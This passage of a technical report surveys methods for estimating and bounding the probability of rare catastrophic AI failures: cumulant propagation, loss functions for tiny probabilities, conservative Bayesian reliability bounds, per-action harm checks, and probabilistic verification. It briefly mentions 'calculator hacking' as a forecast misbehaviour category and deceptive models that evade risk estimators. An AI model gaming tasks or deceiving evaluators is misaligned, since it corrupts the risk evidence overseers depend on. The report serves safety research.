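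In the experiments, the best versions of the method needed about 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling for networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants made the method worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the team has not optimised the code.

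Cumulant propagation also did well on rare events, which the proof does not cover. Wu and colleagues made the final unit output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a small probability. They allowed about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling on that budget is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 2 × 10^-4. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 × 10^-6. It still beat the other methods they tried at probabilities down to about 2 × 10^-8, about two million times the threshold of 10^-14.

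### From random to trained networks

The method works on random networks because their activity stays close to a bell curve, so the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would drop them. The Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, because the result covers a network before training and the Center still needs a way to update the estimate after each training step.

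An example from the Center shows how simple structure in a network can make a layer-by-layer estimate wrong. The network's first layer computes h(x), a complicated yes-or-no function that comes out "yes" half the time. The second layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers agree. They always do, so the true probability is 1. An estimator that keeps no record of how the first layer got its answer treats the two answers as independent coin flips and gives 0.5. A good estimator would have to detect that both layers do the same calculation.

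Some networks may have structure that nobody can find by studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that an observer with realistic computing power can learn nothing from the code beyond what the program does with each input. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, points out that the usual kinds of analysis would fail on weights scrambled this way. This is the main reason the Center wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

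So far this is mostly a plan. The Alignment Research Center is working on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained, and reports partial progress. It has also started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks, according to its blog. Winer says that the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the step from structure to estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

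## How should estimates that span many orders of magnitude be scored?

Researchers compare estimation methods by testing them on events whose true probabilities they already know. A loss function scores the error in each estimate, with lower scores for better estimates. Two loss functions can rank the same methods in opposite orders, so the choice of loss function affects which method a developer would trust for an event too rare to check.

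### Squared error and relative error

The most familiar loss is the squared error, (p̂ − p)². If the true probability p is 10^-14 and the estimate p̂ is 10^-9, the estimate is 100,000 times too high, but the squared error is only 10^-18. An estimate of 0.011 for a probability of 0.01 is 10% too high, yet its squared error is 10^-6, a trillion times larger. In an average over many events, the most common ones therefore contribute almost all of the loss.

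The probabilities in Wu and Hilton's benchmark run from 10^-9 to 10^-5. Estimating the most common event at twice its true probability adds 10^-10 to the total squared error. An estimate for the rarest event would have to be about 10,000 times too high to add as much, and an estimate of zero would add only 10^-18.

Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, which takes its name from the authors of a 1968 paper on telephony:

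D = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂, so a tenfold error in the same direction gives the same loss at 10^-5 as at 10^-14. A tenfold overestimate (p/p̂ = 0.1) gives a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4, while a tenfold underestimate (p/p̂ = 10) gives 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7.

| Size of error | Loss if the estimate is too high | Loss if the estimate is too low |
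|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Factor of 100 | 3.6 | 94 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 |

Small errors have about the same loss in both directions. For large errors, each extra factor of ten adds about 2.3 to the loss for an overestimate but multiplies the loss for an underestimate by ten or more. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

### Why the midpoint on a log scale is too low

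Squared error on the log scale, (log10 p̂ − log10 p)², also depends only on the ratio p̂/p, and it treats overestimates and underestimates equally. Wu and Hilton also report it but point out that it is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that p, the chance that a query causes a catastrophe, is equally likely to be 10^-6 or 10^-10. The chance that the next query causes a catastrophe is then the ordinary average of the two, about 5 × 10^-7. But the forecaster minimizes expected squared log error by reporting the geometric mean, 10^-8, which is 50 times too low.

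| Report | Expected squared log error | Expected Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 (geometric mean) | 4.0 | 49 |
| 5 × 10^-7 (ordinary average) | 6.9 | 3.9 |

The gap between the two averages grows quickly with uncertainty. Suppose the possible values of p follow a bell curve on the log scale (a lognormal distribution), centred on 10^-15 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The average is then about 14 times the median, or 1.4 × 10^-14. Over 10^12 queries, a p of exactly 10^-15 would mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, well within the 1% budget. Including the uncertainty raises the chance to about 1.1%, slightly over the budget. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the average is about 40,000 times the median.

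A forecaster who reports the average will usually seem too cautious. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the true p is below the average about seven times out of eight, but most of the risk comes from the remaining cases.

### A loss with adjustable penalties

The Itakura–Saito loss has a fixed preference for overestimates and cannot handle an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that lets the user change both. They call it the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. It adds up a cost along the line of probabilities between the truth and the estimate:

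B = ∫ |t − p| × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running over every value between p and p̂.

The penalty for an estimate is summed over every value t between the estimate and the true probability p. Each value contributes its distance from p multiplied by a weight that is largest near zero. An underestimate is therefore penalized more than an overestimate of the same absolute size, because the weight is higher below p than above it.

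The parameter α sets how steeply the weight increases as risk approaches zero, and therefore how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. With ε = 0, α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

Here ε is a small shift that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, not the additive error it stood for earlier. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting it by dividing the smallest true probability by the largest error factor of interest, then by 100. For probabilities down to 10^-9 and errors up to a factor of 1,000, that gives 10^-14. If ε is too large, it blurs the differences between the rarest events.

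The last parameter, γ, controls how much rare events count in an average over many events. Without a correction, the loss from a given relative error would vary with the event's probability, in proportion to p^(2−α). Multiplying each loss by p^(α−2) removes this effect, and multiplying by a further p^(−γ) gives rare events extra weight. All events count equally when γ = 0, and an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much when γ = 1.

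When α = 1.5, the score penalizes overestimating by a factor of m as much as underestimating by a factor of m. With ε = 0 and every probability measured as a multiple u of the true one, the penalty for overestimating, after the correction for scale, is the integral of (u − 1)u^(−α) from 1 to m. The penalty for underestimating is the integral of (1 − u)u^(−α) from 1/m to 1. Replacing u with 1/u turns the second integral into that of (u − 1)u^(α−3) from 1 to m. The two are equal for every m if −α = α − 3, which gives α = 1.5.

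This table shows the cost of a tenfold error, with ε and γ both set to zero.

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Underestimate's cost relative to overestimate's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.405 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 284 | 1,750 |

A user can also choose α by starting from the last column. Someone who thinks a tenfold underestimate is ten times as bad as a tenfold overestimate needs an α of about 2.24. No value of α can maintain that ratio for very small errors, because the two penalties become equal as the error shrinks.

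Parulekar and Liu recommend an α of 1.5 for comparing methods in research, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing ordinary products, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risk. For the audit, they also recommend a γ of 1 to 2. At α = 6, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is about 350,000 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate.

### A conflict between symmetry and honesty

Parulekar and Liu argue that correcting for scale does not encourage dishonest estimates, because the correction depends on the true probability, p, not the estimate. This is right if p is a fixed, known number. But the correction does affect a forecaster who is unsure of p, because it gives more weight to the possibility that p is small.

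The forecaster's best report is then the average product of p and its weight, divided by the average weight. In the earlier example, where p is either 10^-6 or 10^-10, setting α = 1.5 and γ = 0 makes the best report 10^-8, the same underestimate that squared log error rewards. With α = 2 and γ = 1, one of the settings Parulekar and Liu use for stress tests, the best report falls to 2 × 10^-10.

The problem disappears when γ = α − 2, because every event then has the same weight. The Itakura–Saito loss, with α = 2 and γ = 0, meets this condition. So does α = 4 with γ = 2, which Parulekar and Liu use for catastrophic-risk audits.

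Economists met the same problem when forecasting volatility, or how much a share price varies. They cannot observe the true volatility on a given day, so they compare forecasts with a noisy measurement. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, shows that squared error still ranks forecasts correctly, on average, when the measurement is noisy but unbiased. So does a loss called QLIKE, which differs from Itakura–Saito only by terms that do not involve the forecast. Several other common losses do not. With normally distributed returns and a simple measurement of volatility, they favour forecasts from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it, depending on the loss.

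Patton later showed that QLIKE is the only loss of this reliable kind that depends only on the ratio of truth to forecast, a result that *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) summarises. The same mathematics applies to uncertain probabilities, so a researcher who wants a loss that depends only on this ratio and rewards forecasting the ordinary average must accept the asymmetry of Itakura–Saito.

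### Opposite rankings of the same estimators

Parulekar and Liu also introduce their own estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common steps. It starts with 2,000 records of a model's internal activity and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards roughly the lowest-scoring 60% and copies the others to bring the total back to 2,000. It then changes the copies at random, without letting any score fall below the cut-off, and repeats these steps until the records produce the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each round keeps 40%, about 23 rounds are enough to reach a probability of 10^-9.

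The random moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's ordinary activity, and the estimate can be far too low if this distribution has the wrong shape. In a check with 12 tokens and hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least three orders of magnitude too low when the distribution was a bell curve, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution that Parulekar and Liu normally use. The method can also reach internal activity that no real input would produce, and it takes 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition, the main alternative.

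The table shows the average loss of both methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with γ = 0.

| Model | Quadratic, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Quadratic, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

Quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate, overtakes splitting at α = 2 because splitting sometimes gives estimates that are much too low. At α = 1.5, the penalty for a thousandfold error is 59 in either direction. At α = 2, it is 5.9 for an overestimate and 992 for an underestimate, so a few bad underestimates can dominate the average.

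*Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) warns of a similar pattern in volatility forecasting, where QLIKE rankings can wrongly favour forecasts that are biased upwards. For a catastrophic risk, the user may want a scoring rule that favours overestimates.

The handling of zeros also changes the ranking. The search methods that came first in Wu and Hilton's tests come last in Parulekar and Liu's, with average losses between 225 and 707 at α = 1.5. Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates, without the adjustment that removed the zeros in Wu and Hilton's tests. They also fixed a bug in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results. The loss for a zero depends on ε, so the choice of ε can make a search method that often returns zero look better or worse. Splitting and quadratic logit decomposition kept the same order over almost all of the four orders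 of magnitude of ε that Parulekar and Liu tried.

Sampling noise also affects the benchmark's "true" probabilities, because the rarest tokens appeared only a few times. The standard error is about 48% at 10^-9, 15% at 10^-8 and 5% at 10^-7. This noise is small compared with errors of several orders of magnitude, but it can change the result of a close comparison. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting was no longer consistently better at α = 1.5 and γ = 0, especially on the two-layer model. It was still better when they gave rarer tokens extra weight. They do not claim, therefore, that splitting is better on every symmetric measure.

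### What a loss function can decide

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves that, apart from some technical exceptions, every loss that rewards reporting the ordinary average is a weighted sum of simple losses, each with its own decision threshold θ. Each simple loss applies to a decision-maker who approves a system whenever the estimate is at or below θ. If the estimate and the truth are on the same side of θ, the decision is right and the loss is zero. Otherwise, the loss is the distance between the truth and θ.

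In the shifted-power family, the weight on each threshold is (θ + ε)^(−α), so α sets how much decisions at low thresholds matter compared with those at high ones. A developer with a single threshold of τ = 10^-14 could put all the weight there. If the true p were 10^-16, estimates of 10^-20 and 10^-15 would then both have zero loss, because both would lead to approval.

The threshold also implies a judgment about how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a threshold of θ suits a decision-maker who considers a false alarm θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as a missed event. A threshold of 10^-14 therefore suits one who considers letting a catastrophe happen about 10^14 times as bad as needlessly refusing one query. The paper also notes that this loss does not distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so it gives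 forecasters no reason to be more precise than the decision requires.

A developer who does not know the exact threshold can use a range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Brier score, a form of squared error for yes-or-no events, by counting only thresholds that are realistic for the decision. For services that answer between 10^10 and 10^13 queries a year, a 1% budget gives thresholds between 10^-12 and 10^-15. Applying the Itakura–Saito weights to this range alone would also solve the problem of zeros. If p were 10^-14, an estimate of zero would receive a penalty of 6.7, the same as an estimate of 10^-15, because no threshold in the range lies between the two. The lowest realistic threshold would replace ε, and the developer would have a reason for choosing it.

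Someone has to make a choice of this kind before a loss function can express it. Patton similarly points out that a volatility loss that favours something other than the true variance may still suit a user who wants that other quantity. Technical requirements leave much of the choice open. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, find that two losses can both handle noisy measurements correctly and still produce completely contradictory rankings.

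The choice of score does not matter if one method is at least as good as another at every threshold, because it is then at least as good under every weighted sum of the losses. Ehm and colleagues suggest checking this by plotting the average loss against the threshold. Parulekar and Liu's results show that neither splitting nor quadratic logit decomposition can be better for every token at every threshold.

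### Scoring bounds and whole distributions

Someone who reports a 95% upper bound needs a different loss, one that rewards reporting a number that p will exceed only 5% of the time. Ehm and colleagues describe the losses that do this. In one of them, the penalty is 0.05 for each order of magnitude by which the bound is too high, and 0.95 for each order of magnitude by which it is too low. Taking logarithms keeps values in the same order, so this loss still rewards the correct 95% bound on a log scale. Squared log error does not reward reporting the average of p, because taking logarithms changes an average.

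If p were 10^-14, the useless bound U = 1 would receive a penalty of 14 × 0.05 = 0.7. A bound of 10^-13 would receive a penalty of 0.05, and a bound of 10^-15 would receive 0.95. The forecaster therefore has a reason to lower the bound, but only while it is unlikely to fall below p.

A forecaster could also report a full distribution of possible values. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that proper losses for distributions penalize errors in opposite directions unequally. If the true distribution is a bell curve, the logarithmic loss penalizes a forecast with half the true variance more than one with double the true variance. The continuous ranked probability loss does the opposite. One forecaster of Covid-19 deaths ranked sixth under the logarithmic loss and second under the continuous ranked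 probability loss. Buchweitz and colleagues add that a proper loss strictly guarantees honest reporting only when the forecaster knows the true distribution.

### Scoring from outcomes alone

All these losses compare an estimate with the true probability, or with a good measurement of it, but after a real release the developer sees only how many failures occurred. Williams and colleagues used two measures to score their predictions of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave.

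For most of their results, they divide the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller. This symmetric multiplicative error suits their purpose because a large relative mistake changes how many incidents a developer should expect. But it is hard to use in a statistical test, and it is undefined when the observed count is zero. To avoid a zero count, they add half a failure to the count and one query to the total, a correction known as Jeffreys smoothing.

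Their formal tests use the binomial log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. For K failures in N queries, the loss is

−[K ln p̂ + (N − K) ln(1 − p̂)].

This is a proper scoring rule and needs no estimate of the true rate, but it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, the opposite of Itakura–Saito. For a rare event, the expected extra loss per query is about 6.7p if the forecast is ten times too high and 1.4p if it is ten times too low. Both losses are proportional to p, so common faults also affect the score more than rare ones.

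Calculator hacking, a fault that the simulation underestimated by a factor of 21, had a large effect on OpenAI's results for this reason. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's average log-likelihood loss was about 3.2 × 10^-5 higher than that of a forecast assuming that nothing would change. The rates for calculator hacking imply that this category alone added about 2.8 × 10^-5 to the difference. The same relative error on a fault 100 times rarer would have added about a hundredth as much.

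For catastrophic failures, outcomes provide very little information. Suppose one forecaster estimates p at 10^-9, another estimates it at 10^-12, and 10^9 queries then pass without a catastrophe. Their log losses are about 1 and 0.001, so the lower forecast wins by about one unit of log-likelihood. The outcome was only 2.7 times as probable under the lower forecast as under the higher one. A single catastrophe would have put the higher forecast ahead by 5.9 units.

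Multiplicative error is misleading in the same example because it depends on the half-failure that Jeffreys smoothing adds. The smoothing turns zero failures in 10^9 queries into an observed rate of 5 × 10^-10. The forecast of 10^-9 then seems to be wrong by a factor of 2 and the forecast of 10^-12 by a factor of 500, even though the absence of failures slightly favours the lower forecast.

Forecasts near the threshold are harder still to separate. It takes about 3.3 × 10^14 queries without a failure, or 330 years of traffic, for the evidence to favor a forecast of 10^-15 over one of 10^-14 by a factor of 20. Until a failure occurs, the lowest forecast always has the best score. If the true p is 10^-14, a forecaster who reports 10^-17 will score better than an honest one in 99% of years. The honest forecaster has the better expected score only because the other would be penalized heavily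 in the remaining 1%.

Researchers can instead test a method on more common events and assume that it will do equally well on rare ones. Parulekar and Liu chose the settings for their splitting method on tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, which ordinary sampling can measure, and then tested it on rarer tokens. Their results show that the ranking of methods can change as tokens become rarer. On the two-layer model, with α = 1.5, quadratic logit decomposition did better on tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10^-7, with a loss of 15 against 89 for splitting, but splitting did better in every rarer group. The ranking also reversed on the four-layer model. A developer who could measure only the more common tokens would have chosen the method that did worse on the rare ones. Even the rarest token in the benchmark was 100,000 times more likely than an event at the 10^-14 threshold.

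## Is a conservative upper bound enough?

A developer who cannot estimate p accurately may still be able to show that it is small. A short argument concludes that this is all a safety case needs:

1. A safety case has to show only that the risk is within the budget.
2. The risk is within the budget if p ≤ τ.
3. If U is a valid upper bound on p, and U ≤ τ, then p ≤ τ.
4. A developer who has such a U therefore does not need an estimate of p.

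If U is certain, the third step is beyond dispute. If U holds only with 95% confidence, the decision-maker also has to allow for the other 5%. If they treat confidence as a probability, then with U = 10^-14 and 10^12 queries a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe could include 1% from cases where the bound is right and up to 5% from cases where it is wrong. To keep the total within 1%, they could allow 0.5% for each part by asking for 99.5% confidence that p is at most 5 × 10^-15. Clean testing alone would then take about 10^15 queries, or more than 1,000 years of traffic, compared with 300 years under the rule of three.

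The argument is therefore of little practical use unless developers can get low bounds in some other way. Researchers have developed at least four.

### Adding an earlier belief to a clean record

An assessor may have reasons to trust a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics can combine this trust with test results, but the assessor normally has to specify how likely every possible value of p is. Few assessors could defend such a full prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with them.

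Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. The assessor names an engineering goal g and a probability b that the system already meets it. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal only just does so, and a system with p above U is only just above it, since these are the hardest to tell apart. After n trials without a failure, the confidence c that p ≤ U is then

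c = b(1 − g)^n / [b(1 − g)^n + (1 − b)(1 − U)^n],

so the number of clean trials needed is about

n ≈ ln[c(1 − b) / ((1 − c)b)] / (U − g).

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million fatality-free miles by the classical method. A conservative method that includes the assessor's prior belief requires 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it requires 476 million, because the method applies the worst case to the remaining 90% of the probability.

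Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the language model meets a goal of 10^-16. Reaching 95% confidence in a bound of 10^-14 then takes about 7.5 × 10^13 failure-free queries, or 75 years of traffic instead of 300. The bound can never fall below the goal, however long the test runs, because the assessor has given no reason to think that the system does better than that.

A bound on p is not the only thing an assessor can calculate this way. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the lowest possible probability that a system will handle its next m queries without failing, given k clean queries so far. With the same two-part belief, it is the smallest value, over all y above g, of

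[b(1 − g)^(k+m) + (1 − b)(1 − y)^(k+m)] / [b(1 − g)^k + (1 − b)(1 − y)^k].

Here y is the failure probability of a system that misses the goal. The worst value of y is neither very small nor large, because a system with a very small y will probably survive the next year anyway, and one with a large y would probably have failed already. With g = 10^-16, b = 90% and 10^12 queries a year, the formula gives these results.

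| Clean record | Highest possible chance of catastrophe in the next year |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1 year | 2.6% |
| 3.5 years | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 0.4% |

A record of 3.5 × 10^12 clean queries would therefore be enough for the 1% budget. A developer who started from the same belief but first bounded p, then added the chance that the bound is wrong, would need about 500 years of clean traffic, even with the best division of the 1% between the two. That calculation assumes that a catastrophe is certain whenever p exceeds the bound U, although a system that was so likely to fail would be very unlikely to have passed the test. Salako and Muhammad stress that conservatism is relative to the claim, and that the worst prior for one claim is not the worst for another. A developer should therefore bound the chance of a catastrophe in the period, since that is what the budget limits.

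The developer needs less clean traffic because it starts with a 90% belief. With a 50% belief, it would need about 28 years of clean traffic. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by ordinary methods. A language model developer would need comparable evidence.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the test record must also come from the same version of the software. Each retrained model therefore needs its own test record. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) adds that the test queries must match real use and that the judge must recognise failures. Even slight correlations between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent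 Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

### The worst hypothesis that is still plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before an AI system takes it. The paper compares the check to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all equally consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a real danger, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is at least as high as the right member's.

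The method ranks hypotheses by their posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data so far. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least a fraction f of the combined probability of that hypothesis and every more probable one. For example, suppose four hypotheses have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and f is 5%. The method keeps the first three and drops the last, which makes up only 1% of the total. The bound on an action's risk is the highest probability of harm under any remaining hypothesis.

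Let β be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

f < β × (prior probability of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − β, the bound is valid for every action at every time. This fits a risk budget well. With β = 0.5% and a limit of 5 × 10^-15 on each action, the chance of harm over 10^12 actions is at most 1%.

The bound is extremely cautious. If the true hypothesis had a prior probability of one in a million, f would have to be below 5 × 10^-9. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of one in 100 million could then block an action. A simpler bound in the same paper multiplies every hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm under it, takes the largest product and divides it by β times the true hypothesis's prior probability. With these numbers, that is the same as multiplying the largest product by 200 million,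 so the bound can easily exceed 1.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Ten hidden binary digits determine the average reward from each lever, so there are 1,024 hypotheses. If a reward is too high, the machine explodes, which counts as harm and ends the game. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, f would have to be below about 0.00005. The check rejected almost every action when f was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. When f was large, the method usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

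The risk limit on each action also has to be low enough for the length of the game. With a limit of 10%, explosions were common even when the check used the true probabilities, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

To use the method on a real system, a developer would need a set of hypotheses that includes the true one and a way to calculate their posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list the calculation as an open problem and suggest training a neural network to approximate it, which would introduce errors.

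### Proving parts of the input space safe

Some bounds need no prior beliefs and hold with certainty. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with a box that contains every possible input to a network. They calculate a range that is sure to contain every output the box can produce. If the whole range is safe, they mark the box as safe, and if the whole range is unsafe, they mark it as unsafe. Otherwise they split the box and try again on each part. At any point,

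U = 1 − (total probability of the boxes proved safe).

The total probability of the boxes proved unsafe is a lower bound, L.

The ranges are often too wide, which is why the boxes need splitting. Suppose a network calculates x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x separately gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the box in half narrows the range to −0.5 to 0.5. Boetius and colleagues calculate ranges in a more sophisticated way, but their method has the same kind of weakness.

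They applied the method to ACAS Xu, a set of small networks designed to help crewless aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The table shows lower and upper bounds on how often three of the networks break a safety rule when every input is equally likely. The exact rates come from a slower method, which took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
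|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| B | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| C | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

The lowest upper bound in the table, 0.29%, is about 300 billion times the threshold of 10^-14. Boetius and colleagues also do not correct for rounding errors, which would matter at that threshold because double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits.

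The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. In a test based on US census data, with a network of only ten units, the method handled seven input variables in under 30 minutes but failed to finish eight within an hour. With four variables, a network of 10,000 units took hardly any longer than a small one.

More recent methods have extended the range somewhat. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled inputs to decide where to split the boxes. On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, its upper bounds on the chance of an unsafe output ranged from 1.5% to 8.7%. For one rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the upper and lower bounds were 65 percentage points apart. In the ACAS Xu tests, the method also set aside any region with a probability below 10^-5.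 Unproved regions count towards U, and a single region of about that probability could add a billion times τ.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on whether units inside the network are active, instead of splitting the inputs. Their method can handle image classifiers with 3,072 inputs. In one set of tests on classifiers of this size, the question was whether a network would still classify a given image correctly at least 95% of the time after slight noise was added. The better of the method's two versions answered this within two minutes in 57% of cases. A yes still allows a failure rate of up to 5%. The method also estimates some of the probabilities by sampling, so its answers are not certain, but the confidence in them usually exceeds 99.99%.

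### A one-sided guarantee for importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate much smaller probabilities, but it can also miss a whole type of failure without any sign that something is wrong. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) addresses this danger by estimating an upper bound instead of the probability itself. The tester first runs the system on sampled inputs and trains a neural network to recognise a region that contains all the failures and possibly some harmless inputs. The tester then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region, which cannot be lower than the probability of failure.

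This is easier because the tester knows the shape of the learned region and can work out which of its points are most likely. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) defines the guarantee for an estimate p̂ as

Pr[p̂ < (1 − e)p] ≤ β,

where e is the largest acceptable relative underestimate and β is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. There is no limit on how far p̂ may be above p. The number of samples must grow only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. Going from a probability of 10^-7 to one of 10^-14 would then take about twice as many samples, whereas ordinary sampling would take ten million times as many.

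The guarantee is valid only if the region contains every failure. For some physical systems, a tester can ensure this. If a car's braking test always becomes more dangerous as the speed rises and the distance shrinks, one safe result proves that every slower and more distant case is safe. The region can then include everything the tests have not ruled out. Prompts have no such order, since a harmless rewording can change a model's response completely. A tester who included every prompt not proved safe would get a bound close to 1.

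### When the bound is too high to use

None of these methods has come close to a useful bound for a large language model. With a guaranteed bound of 0.29% per query and a total risk budget of 1%, a system could answer only three queries. Better methods will help with some networks, but if 3-SAT is as hard as it seems, every fast method must give poor bounds for some harmless networks.

This limits how often developers can use the argument, but the argument remains valid because a high bound doesn't lead anyone to approve a dangerous system. A high bound can also justify a small release. For example, a billion tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10^-9, which keeps N × U at or below 1% for up to about 3.3 million queries.

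A high upper bound is frustrating mainly because the developer cannot tell whether to fix the system or improve the proof. A lower bound can settle this. After a minute, network B's failure rate could have been anywhere from zero to 1.55%. After an hour, the lower bound was 0.08%, so no better proof could have brought the upper bound down to 10^-14.

### Conservatism that multiplies

Safety cases often break a risk into steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires a user to ask for help with an attack, the model to agree, the answer to be correct, the user to carry out the attack and the defences to fail. If each step has a probability of 1 in 1,000 once the earlier ones have happened, p is 10^-15, a tenth of τ. A cautious analyst might use 1 in 100 for each step. The product is 10^-10, which is 100,000 times too high and 10,000 times τ. Each margin looks reasonable, but together they would prevent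 the deployment of a system that is safe enough.

The analyst can avoid much of this by combining the uncertainties instead of the bounds. Suppose the median estimate for each of the five steps is 1 in 1,000 and the 95% upper bound is 1 in 100. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the log scale, they partly cancel out, and the 95% upper bound on the product is 1.7 × 10^-13, or about 170 times the median estimate. Multiplying the five bounds gives a figure 100,000 times the median, which is an upper bound with about 99.99% confidence instead of the 95% the analyst wanted.

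The lower figure is still 17 times τ, so the system would fail under either figure without better evidence about the steps. The cancellation also depends on the errors being independent. If the analyst relied on the same faulty assumption at every step, all five estimates could be too low, and the full margin of 100,000 might be necessary. The overstatement is much smaller when an analyst adds risks instead of multiplying them, since a sum of risks that are each overstated tenfold is only ten times too high.

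### Estimates that usually run high

A developer without a proved bound might use an estimator that tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu describe the upward bias of one such estimator, quadratic logit decomposition, as a hedge against missed dangers. The method assumes that two parts of a model's internal activity are independent, but its preparation step only makes them uncorrelated. Extreme values in real activity can also distort the result.

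This distortion is not necessarily upwards. If the two parts tend to reach dangerous values together, treating them as independent gives an estimate that is too low. An estimator that overestimates risk on average could still be a thousand times too low in one case out of 100. If these rare underestimates happen on deceptive models, overestimating on average won't protect the developer in the cases that matter most.

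Testing could turn such an estimator into something closer to a bound. Suppose a developer tries it on many events with known probabilities and finds it more than 100 times too low for at most 5% of them. Multiplying each estimate by 100 then gives a number that is high enough for about 95% of similar events. But the events with known probabilities are common enough to measure, and the developer has no direct way to check that a catastrophe is similar to them.

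### Choosing the wrong system

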